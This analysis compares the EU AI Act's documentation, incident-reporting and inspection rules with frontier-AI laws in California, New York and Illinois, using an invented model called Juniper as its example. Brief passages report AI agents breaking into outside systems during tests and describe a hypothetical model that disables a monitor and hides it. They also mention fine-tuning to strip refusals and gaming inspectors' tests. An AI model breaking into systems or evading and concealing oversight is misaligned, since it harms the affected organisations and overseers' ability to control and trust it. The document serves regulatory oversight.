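| Computing power used for training | To two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |

The AI Office can request only the items from a completed form that it or a national authority strictly needs for its work at the time. Each request has to state its legal basis and purpose.

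Some answers on the form are also more precise for the AI Office than for downstream companies. If a model has 200 billion parameters, the AI Office can learn that figure, while a downstream company learns only that the number lies between 100 and 500 billion. The range helps protect the trade secret because a rival posing as a customer gains little from it, yet it is precise enough for a company planning its hardware.

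The form has no field for test results, safeguards or the system prompt. The omission of test results is odd, because Article 53 expressly requires the technical documentation to include the results of a model's evaluation. For models with systemic risk, another chapter of the code requires detailed records of tests and safeguards, which the AI Office can request. For other models, the AI Office would have to ask for test results as additional information.

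The gap also limits what readers can learn about updates from the form. If Juniper's developer had completed it on Monday, Wednesday's edit to the system prompt and Thursday's retrained filter would not have made any field inaccurate.

### The Safety and Security Model Report

Signatories whose models pose systemic risk also have to write a Safety and Security Model Report, which explains why the company considers the model safe enough to release. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of which the non-profit Future of Life Institute hosts online, sets out what the report must contain.

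The company describes the model, its development, and how the available versions differ in their risks and safeguards. It provides the system prompt and the topics on which the model should refuse instructions. It also describes how it expects people to use the model, including any use in developing or testing other models.

The company then has to justify its conclusion that the risks are acceptable, with a margin for error, and identify the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate this justification. This requirement suits models that keep changing, and it resembles the conditional audit findings that Brundage and colleagues propose. Juniper's developer might write that the chemistry risk is acceptable as long as the filter stops at least 95% of dangerous requests. The filter stopped 98% on Monday but only 91% by Thursday evening, so the justification no longer held.

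The evidence includes all test results that help explain the risks, the methods used to get those results, and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each test. The AI Office can ask for more samples. The company also compares the risk with and without its safeguards, describes the safeguards' limitations, and outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. It must attach any available reports by outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, or explain why no outsider tested the model.

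The AI Office gets the report by the time the model goes on the market. The company may redact this copy only where national security law requires it. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it promptly sends an interim version with its reasons for proceeding and any material changes in the wider risk landscape. A model could therefore be in public use for three weeks before the AI Office sees the full test results.

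The public may get much less. Signatories publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can remove details that would weaken their safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information, but the summary must still describe the results and protections in general terms. They do not have to publish anything about a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. To qualify, the newer model must score no higher on quick tests of ability, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and the company must know of no other reason to think it is more dangerous. The company makes this comparison itself but must justify it to the AI Office.

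### Deadlines for reporting incidents

The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code sets fixed deadlines, which run from the day the provider learns that its model was involved. A provider must report even if it only has a reasonable suspicion that its model caused the harm.

| Result of the incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
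| Serious cybersecurity breach, including the removal of model weights from secure storage | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model's part in it and the company's response. The company can leave out facts it does not yet have if it records that they are missing, and it can provide the root cause analysis later. It sends an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports go to the AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities, but these deadlines do not require the company to tell its customers.

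The deadlines are short enough to be useful, but a company that does not monitor how people use its model may not learn for months that the model was involved in an incident. The code therefore also requires signatories to look for incidents in sources such as police reports, news stories and social media, and to help users and downstream companies report them.

### When the provider changes its own model

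The European Commission interprets the word "model" broadly. It considers a model to begin with its large pre-training run, and it counts everything the provider later does to it as development of the same model, even after the model goes on sale. *EU Commission* (2025), the law firm Orrick's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, confirms that no amount of further training by the original provider creates a new model.

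This prevents a provider from escaping its record by renaming a product. Computation from later training also counts toward the model's total. If pre-training took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and later reinforcement learning added 2 × 10²⁴, the total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ would cross the systemic-risk threshold, and the provider would have to notify the Commission within two weeks. A drawback of the broad reading is that the grace period until August 2027 may also cover later versions of a model that was on the market before August 2025.

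Later versions do not count as new models, so the duty to update is important. Signatories revise the Model Documentation Form whenever a relevant fact in it changes, including when they release another version. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*, they keep old editions until ten years after the model went on the market. The period does not restart with each edition, so a provider that replaces a form in the ninth year may delete the old one a year later. Signatories keep their records of serious incidents for at least five years.

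The standard for updating the Model Report is looser. A signatory must update it when there are reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the case for the model's safety. The code's examples include further training, new tools, more computation for each answer, a serious incident or near miss, and a better test method that casts doubt on earlier results. If the signatory makes the change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. It must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally, with a version number and a log of what changed and why.

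For its most capable models on the market, a company also sends an updated report at least every six months. It can skip this update if the model's abilities, tendencies and tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk the company has identified.

If Juniper's model posed systemic risk, these rules could have required a full assessment before web search launched on Tuesday, provided the tool materially weakened the safety case. Juniper could have waited until the report's next update to record the removal of the line about doctors, since that line has little to do with large-scale harm, even though the report would have contained an outdated system prompt in the meantime.

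Thursday's filter is the difficult case. The drop in its success rate would have justified an update, but nobody at the company knew about it. The code tries to prevent such oversights with lighter tests at trigger points that the company chooses and justifies in advance. These can depend on time, computing power, stage of development or the model's tools, among other things. The code's examples don't include retraining a filter, so rerunning the 200 requests would have depended on the company thinking to list it.

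### When another company changes the model

A downstream company that modifies a model can become a provider itself. The European Commission applies this only to changes that significantly alter the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. Its indicator is computing power, and the company normally becomes a provider if its changes use more than one third of the computation that went into the original model.

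A common rule of thumb estimates the computation *C* for training a language model from its number of parameters *N* and the number of tokens *D* that it processes:

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹²), or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the one-third threshold is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A medical software company then trains the model further on 50 billion tokens of clinical text, which takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹⁰), or 6 × 10²² FLOP. That is 1% of the original computation, so the company does not become a provider. Because the parameter count is the same in both calculations, the company would reach the threshold only by training on about a third as many tokens as the original developer, or nearly 1.7 trillion.

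The result changes if the medical company does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it. The guidelines then set the cutoff at one third of the general threshold for that type of model. This is one third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²², for the model in the example. The company's 6 × 10²² FLOP exceeds this cutoff, so the same training now makes it a provider.

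The substitute threshold in this example is 60 times lower than the real one. It will nearly always be lower, because models in each category normally exceed the general threshold that defines it. Yet under the Model Documentation Form, downstream companies receive neither the computing power nor the amount of data used to train the model, the two figures they would most need to work out whether they exceed the real threshold. A downstream company should ask the provider for the computing power figure before it starts training.

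A company that becomes a provider by modifying a model has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model posed systemic risk, the modified one does too, and the new provider also takes on the Article 55 duties. The Commission expects few companies to reach the threshold at present.

Computing power is a poor measure of some dangerous changes. Fine-tuning the example model on 300 harmful answers of 500 tokens each would take about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly one part in 33 million of the original computation, and could still remove many of its refusals. The Commission describes its threshold as indicative and requires an assessment of each case, so it might still treat a company that did this as a provider. But the company could not use the threshold to predict that decision. The advantage of the threshold is that thousands of small businesses can adapt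 a model without hiring a lawyer to find out whether they have become its provider.

### Whether authorities can trust what developers write

The developer completes the form, runs most of the tests, sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, and decides whether a change has undermined its safety case. This gives a company many opportunities to hide a problem, and even an honest company may overrate its own work.

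The code gives the AI Office several ways to check what companies report about models with systemic risk. Outside evaluators must normally test the model before release. After release, the company must give an adequate number of them free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. The company cannot retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The AI Office can also inspect models directly, and the risk of fines gives companies a reason to report accurately.

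These checks have limits. A company can release a model without first using outside testers if it searches for them early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and fails to appoint anyone qualified. The five random samples mainly help readers interpret a test and are too few to verify its score. If the AI Office drew five of Juniper's 200 chemistry requests after Thursday's change, it would have about a 62% chance of seeing none of the 18 failures.

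The AI Office also needs staff to read the reports. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter recommended expanding the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify after August 2026. These discussions are more likely to clarify vague answers than to expose false ones.

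The objection is therefore stronger for general-purpose models below the systemic-risk threshold. The safety chapter does not require their providers to bring in outside evaluators, and their documentation may go unread unless the AI Office has a reason to request it. Their lower expected risk justifies some of this difference, but the threshold is based on computing power, which has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do.

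### Whether downstream companies receive enough

Downstream companies must answer to their customers and regulators for products whose main component they did not build. The standard form describes what the model is for and how to connect it, but includes little about how well it works or where it fails. A hospital choosing a model for its appointment service would find the maximum input length in the form, but no error rate for medical questions.

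The form is only a minimum. Downstream companies can ask for any further information they need to understand the model's abilities and limitations or to comply with the Act, and signatories normally have to answer within 14 days. This right should cover the hospital's error rate and the medical software company's computing figure.

Customers have a right to ask for information, but providers can withhold trade secrets and confidential business information, and a small company may not know what to ask. The right also works poorly for updates, because a customer cannot ask about a change it has not noticed. Signatories must give downstream companies the information in the latest form, but the transparency chapter sets no notice period before a change takes effect, and many changes never appear in the form. If the hospital's service ran on Juniper, the hospital could receive an up-to-date form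 on Friday and still not know that the instruction to refer patients to a doctor had been removed on Wednesday.

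## The European Commission's power to inspect a model

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, order changes and impose fines. The hospital that runs its appointment service on Juniper, by contrast, has to take much of the developer's paperwork on trust.

### From a question to a fine

The AI Office normally begins with technical discussions, which it has mainly relied on so far. If these are not enough, it may use its formal powers, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

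Suppose Juniper's model poses systemic risk. Its developer has told the AI Office that the chemistry filter stops 98% of dangerous requests, but a company that builds on Juniper complains that the real figure is lower. *Article 91* of the AI Act lets the European Commission request the documents the Act requires the developer to write, and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state a deadline and the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The developer might reply with Monday's test results, which were accurate then but may be out of date.

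The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before it sends the request, asks for access or asks for corrective measures. The dialogue before access covers the company's internal tests, safeguards and procedures. The company has no right to a dialogue at any of these stages.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The office can do this to check compliance if the information obtained under Article 91 is insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, typically after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission. These investigations don't require a prior request for documents, so the Commission can skip that step in the cases where delay might do the most harm.

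Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can order a provider to reduce a risk only where an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level, so a worrying written answer would not be enough. Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall a model do not have this condition, though they must still be "necessary and appropriate". A provider can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to how companies settle competition cases without a finding against them.

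The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for inspections and fines, allows interim measures in emergencies before formal proceedings begin. These can include keeping a model off the market. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, and the Commission must make a prima facie finding that the company broke the Act.

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million cap applies when turnover is below €500 million, so a developer with sales of €200 million could still be fined that much. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion. Christoph also gives a lower cap of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 contains only the one cap. A lower cap for refusal would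 make it cheaper for a company hiding a serious breach to refuse the inspection and pay the fine.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus evidence. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine the Commission imposes.

### What an access decision can cover

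The Act mentions interfaces, source code and other "appropriate technical means". The implementing regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, is much more specific.

| What the Commission may require | Why a regulator would want it | What risk it creates |
|---|---|---|
| Access through an API | To repeat the company's tests with its own questions | Small, unless the company has switched off the filters |
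| Internal access | To reach versions and tools that customers never see | Someone who steals an evaluator's login can reach them too |
| Source code | To check that a safeguard described in a report is actually connected | Flaws in the code become known to more people |
| Model weights | To fine-tune the model, study its internals or compare two versions | Theft of the entire model, which nobody can undo |
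| Hosting infrastructure | To see which model and filters really handle customers' requests | Exposure of customers' data; disruption of a live service |
| Inspecting and changing the system state during use | To pause a task, alter what the system holds in memory and watch what follows | Design secrets leak; altered systems may behave in ways that never occur in normal use |
| Minimum speed and capacity | To finish the tests on time | Testing takes up hardware that serves customers |
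| Switching off logs of the Commission's access | To hide the test questions from the company | Nobody at the company can trace a leak or a careless evaluator |

Under the regulation, the Commission's access may include "all levels of access granted to employees of the provider" but is not limited to these. In principle, the Commission could ask for something that no single employee has, such as access to the weights, the filters and the customer-facing servers together. This exceeds even AL3, the deepest level of access that Charnock and colleagues propose for outside evaluators, which does not involve handing over the weights.

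The requirement on speed matters because a company could obstruct an inspection by providing a slow connection. A test with 10,000 questions takes nearly a week at one request a minute, but 17 minutes at ten a second. The regulation also forbids technical or other constraints that "materially impede" an appropriate evaluation, a ban that should cover low request limits and accounts that keep expiring.

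The power over logs is the most contentious item. A developer that read the test questions in its logs could train the filter to pass, and would also learn what the investigators suspected. But companies keep logs to detect intruders, and an inspection may involve their most sensitive systems. If a copy of the weights appeared on a criminal forum a month later, the developer would have no record to show whether it had leaked during the inspection.

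The Commission can switch logs off only as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. It could reduce the risk further by keeping its own record, or by letting the company keep an encrypted log that both sides must agree to open, though the regulation requires neither.

### Protections for the company

Any access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation", and the Commission has to name the technical means, components, conditions and deadline in its decision. In the dispute over Juniper's filter, the AI Office could easily justify testing the model with the filter on and off, but it would struggle to justify demanding the code that selected the training data. This protection is weaker when the objective is broad, and the Commission writes the objective. An investigation into whether a model could escape human control, for example, might justify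 access to almost anything.

The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can choose them through an open call or a procurement procedure, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. When judging their independence, it must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources; earlier appointments by the Commission; and contracts with the provider under investigation or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must also declare their interests.

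A contract within that period does not automatically disqualify anyone. An absolute ban could have excluded many qualified people, because evaluators usually learn this work by testing models under agreements with the developers. The provider can object to an expert but has no veto. The Commission may end an appointment if the provider's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria, if a change in the expert's circumstances casts serious doubt on their independence, or if the expert fails to protect confidential information.

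Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security procedures throughout their appointment, and the Commission must assess those procedures beforehand. The regulation does not name a security standard, so a university laboratory with a locked server room and a contractor equipped to resist foreign intelligence services might both satisfy the regulation, although only the contractor should hold the weights of a leading model.

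Other rules protect secrets once a case is heading toward a fine. The Commission's file may include a rival's test results or a customer's complaint, and the accused company needs to know the evidence without learning its competitors' secrets. The company receives the documents mentioned in the preliminary findings, with confidential parts redacted. It can also hire and name in advance a small group of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who can normally read the whole file without redactions, except for the internal papers of the Commission and other authorities. They must not pass on what they read, even to their client. Anyone in the group who takes a job with the company or a competitor during the investigation or the following three years must tell the Commission and assure it that they no longer have access to the documents.

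This arrangement can weaken the defence. The engineers who built Juniper's filter would be most likely to spot a mistake in the Commission's test, but they might see only a redacted account of it. The outside experts have one week to ask for a fuller version that the company can read, and the Commission grants such requests only in exceptional cases.

### How the Commission has used the powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. They were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents such providers in the EU.

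Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. It separately asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Some providers received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. Euractiv reported that a company that ignores a request gets another one before it risks a fine. Article 101 does not require a second request, so this appears to be the Commission's practice.

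The Commission's tone hardened after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems during tests, including a July break-in by OpenAI's agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). By 9 October the Commission had demanded information about the attacks from both companies, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). It had found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarised a Euronews report.

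*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) lists further questions from November about how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor.

As far as is publicly known, the Commission has not issued a decision requiring access to a model. In early December, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to OpenAI and Anthropic and was assessing their replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Formal proceedings could open in December or January. Their legal basis is uncertain because the Act exempts research, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers incidents that began during testing.

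The Commission's caution so far fits the Act, which allows a compliance inspection only if the Commission has insufficient information. It also resembles the early enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months of those rules taking effect, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

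### Security, trade secrets and a staff of 36

While the draft regulation was open for comment in spring 2026, the law firm CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) drew attention to the breadth of the access powers and the tight rules on companies' defence. A developer's main argument against deep access is security. Each additional person with access to the weights is a possible target for thieves, and the Commission's own first question to developers was how they prevent theft. Trade secrets are another concern, because an expert who has studied one company's training code could later take that knowledge to a job at a competitor. The experts who inspect the model face no equivalent of the three-year rule for a company's outside advisers.

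The Commission argues that it cannot enforce safety duties if it has to believe whatever companies write. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, signatories including three non-profit organisations and the AI researcher Stuart Russell make the same point. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results, and they ask the Commission to use its full range of powers, including evaluations and fines.

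Security is a strong objection to copying the weights off the developer's servers, but a much weaker one to structured access on those servers, where evaluators could run nearly every test in the table. The Commission would be justified in taking a copy mainly if it suspected the company of tampering with the tests.

It is less clear whether the AI Office has enough staff. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* gives a similar figure for all the office's AI safety staff. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation of at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reports that recruitment has been slow,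 although the safety unit has attracted some leading researchers.

If 12 of the 36 worked full time on inspections in teams of four, and each inspection took three months, the unit could complete 12 inspections a year. That might be enough to examine each leading developer once or twice, but far too few to follow every update. Anthropic alone changed Fable 5's filters twice within six weeks. Outside experts would add capacity, but Commission staff would still have to direct their work and judge the results.

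So the unit can probably use deep access well in a few carefully chosen cases. Asking for everything would be a mistake, because four people could spend three months learning a large company's source code and have little time left to test the model. The prospect of an inspection may also improve companies' answers to ordinary requests, just as the possibility of a tax audit encourages honest returns, but this effect will fade if the Commission never inspects anyone.

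The AI Office is also considering other arrangements. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invites experts to a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of the most advanced models, and Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). Martino Lena argues that access is necessary but leaves the companies to define "safe" and decide when to stop testing. An inspector can find that Juniper's filter stops 91% of dangerous requests and still have no agreed standard for whether that is enough.

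### What the regulation leaves open

The regulation refers to access to a "general-purpose AI model", but many important safeguards, such as Juniper's filter and system prompt, are outside the model. A demand for internal or employee-level access would probably cover them, but a company could dispute that. The regulation also does not specify whether access to weights includes the right to take a copy, or whether anyone will publish an evaluation's findings. The hospital might never learn that the AI Office had tested Juniper, or what it found.

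The largest gap is that inspectors may not see the version of a service that caused harm. Suppose the AI Office demands access in November to investigate harm that occurred on the Friday when Juniper's filter was letting through 9% of dangerous requests. By then the developer has retrained the filter twice and replaced the smaller model that handled a third of the questions. It could give the inspectors complete access to the current service, and they still wouldn't see the version that was running that Friday.

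The Commission treats later versions as part of the same model, so its decision could arguably cover the old version if it still exists. The Commission could also order the company to preserve the current version from the date of the decision. But the regulation does not require anyone to keep earlier versions in working order. To inspect the old version, the inspectors would need its weights as well as that Friday's filter, system prompt, tools and rules for sending questions to the smaller model.

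The regulation handles changes after an inspection somewhat better. The Commission can receive information from a company in near real time for as long as it decides, which would let it watch for later changes. It can also reopen a closed case if the model's systemic risks change significantly, so a favourable result for one version does not protect all later versions.

The problem grows with time because the Commission can impose a fine up to five years after a breach, and each request for information or access restarts that period, up to a total of ten years. Under the Code of Practice, a developer would still have the old documentation for most of that time. But to check whether the documentation was accurate, the Commission would need a working copy of the version it describes. The Commission could solve much of this problem by requiring providers of models with systemic risk to keep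 a working copy of every version covered by a Model Report.

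## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Laws in California, New York and Illinois make developers publish documents about their own safety practices and send a few confidential reports to a state office. Illinois will also make the largest developers pay for a yearly outside audit from 2028. None of the three states gives its officials anything like the Commission's power to inspect a model. California acted first, and the other two copied much of its wording.

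### What California requires

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, deals with "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition would not cover a case in which Juniper gave one patient fatal advice.

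A "frontier model" is one whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Any company that has trained or begun training one is a "frontier developer". The heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how the company decides whether a model has dangerous abilities, what it does about them, and how it uses outside testers, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

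The law sets no minimum standard for these practices, but it requires the company to follow its own framework. If Juniper's developer had promised in its framework to repeat the chemistry test after every change to the filter, skipping the test on Thursday would have broken state law. If the framework had promised tests only "where appropriate", skipping it would probably have been legal. A company that makes specific promises therefore takes on more legal risk than one that makes vague promises, which unfortunately gives companies a reason to be vague.

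Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, giving the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, along with a website and a means of contact. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the part outside evaluators played and the other steps they took under the framework. A system card can contain all of this. The report need not include the system prompt or the amount of computing power, and a separate California law covers training data.

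A "substantially modified version" of a model also needs a report. The law does not define the phrase, so each developer sets its own rule and must explain it in its framework. Juniper's developer could have decided that new weights count as a substantial modification but a retrained filter does not. Readers could at least see the rule and object to it.

Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years, but they do not have to send it to the state. California officials normally see the same version of a developer's framework as the public, whereas the EU's code gives the AI Office far more than the public sees.

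Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models in-house, normally every three months.

SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can warn the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. Other employees rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects them when they report violations. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to the person who made a report. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the punishment without the warning.

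The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. A smaller frontier developer must report incidents and publish the basic facts about its models, yet faces no penalty under that clause for failing to do so.

### Incidents and deadlines

A frontier developer must tell the Office of Emergency Services about a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

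The definition is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, but it covers loss of control and theft of or tampering with the weights only if they cause death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. If thieves copied a model's weights, the developer would not have to report it to California until somebody was hurt. The EU's code requires a report of such a theft within five days, whether or not anyone is hurt.

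New York and Illinois use the same definition but shorten the deadline to 72 hours, and that period can start earlier than in California. Suppose Juniper's engineers find logs on 1 March suggesting that the model disabled a monitor and hid the fact, and an investigation confirms this on 11 March. Under California's rule, the company could argue that it discovered the incident on 11 March and had until 26 March to report it. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the company learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. That could well be 1 March, with the report due on 4 March. New York uses the same test, with the company's own "determination" as an alternative starting point, and lawyers will probably dispute which one applies.

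Incident reports give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened. In all three states, a developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to, while the EU's code requires updates every four weeks and a final report.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley. When the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, it will bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services.

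The statement gives the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. It contains nothing about the model, but it establishes which companies are covered and whom to call in an emergency. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is a small sum for a business with $500 million in revenue. The office's power to make rules may matter more, since it can consider requiring developers to provide more information after an incident and to send their frameworks directly. New York also requires frameworks to describe "in detail" how a company "handles" each subject, while California requires them to describe how it "approaches" each one. New York's wording may discourage the vaguest promises. The act has no section on whistleblowers.

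Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The law largely follows California's and New York's but adds an audit requirement.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Safety framework; transparency reports; yearly anonymised information on incidents from 2027 | The same documents; a list of registered large developers; yearly information on incidents from 2028 | The same documents, with machine-readable risk summaries; a list of registered large developers; a redacted audit report; yearly information on incidents from 2029 |
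| The state, in confidence | Incident reports within 15 days; summaries of in-house risk; whistleblowers' reports | Incident reports within 72 hours; summaries of in-house risk | Incident reports within 72 hours; summaries of in-house risk; whistleblowers' reports |
| Auditors | No audit required | No audit required | All materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents |
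| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Mostly January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |

All three states exempt the confidential reports from their public-records laws, so a journalist cannot obtain them by request. New York's exemption seems to contain a drafting error. It covers summaries of in-house risk under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422, so a requester might challenge the exemption.

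### The Illinois audit

Each year a large developer in Illinois will have to hire an independent auditor with access to experts in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment cannot depend on the audit's result. But the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one the following year.

The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with its duties on frameworks, transparency reports, in-house summaries and honest statements, and also assesses the company's internal controls. The required audit does not cover incident reporting, which is in a different section of the act. The company may insist that auditors read sensitive documents on its premises, and may forbid them to copy the documents or take notes.

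Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials who ask for access also get a redacted version. The auditor, a private firm hired by the developer, can therefore read passages that state regulators cannot. The act exempts unredacted copies held by officials from public-records requests, which implies that officials might sometimes hold them, but it gives officials no clear right to an unredacted copy.

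An audit of compliance is also different from an audit of safety. Suppose Juniper's developer writes a framework that requires the filter to stop at least 80% of dangerous chemistry requests. If records show that it stopped 91%, the auditor can report that the company complied without judging whether 80% was a sensible threshold. The Illinois act doesn't expressly entitle the auditor to test the model, so an audit based only on documents could satisfy the act and still fall short of AAL-1, the lowest of the assurance levels proposed for AI audits.

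Even so, the audit is an advance on the California and New York laws, which, as the law firm Akerman points out, have no clear mechanism yet for checking that developers follow their own frameworks. An auditor with the unredacted papers would have a good chance of noticing that Juniper's developer had promised a test and skipped it.

### The 10²⁶ threshold

All these duties depend on a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train, including some that advanced the state of the art.

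These models appear to fall below the threshold even when later training is counted roughly as the statutes require. The three statutes, in almost identical words, count the original training run together with "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Anthropic's figure already includes reinforcement learning, according to a clarification that *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, attributes to the company.

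The counting rule can produce odd results. In this invented history of Juniper's model, the developer keeps training it after launch.

| Stage | Operations added | Running total | Frontier model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10²⁵ | 6 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Reinforcement learning before launch | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 8.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Spring update | 1 × 10²⁵ | 9.5 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Autumn update | 1 × 10²⁵ | 1.05 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

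The developer does not have to publish a transparency report at launch, when the public knows least about the model, but must publish one for a routine update months later. If it had planned the autumn update from the start, it might have counted as a frontier developer all along, because California and New York include companies that intend to use enough computing power, but outsiders cannot see a company's plans.

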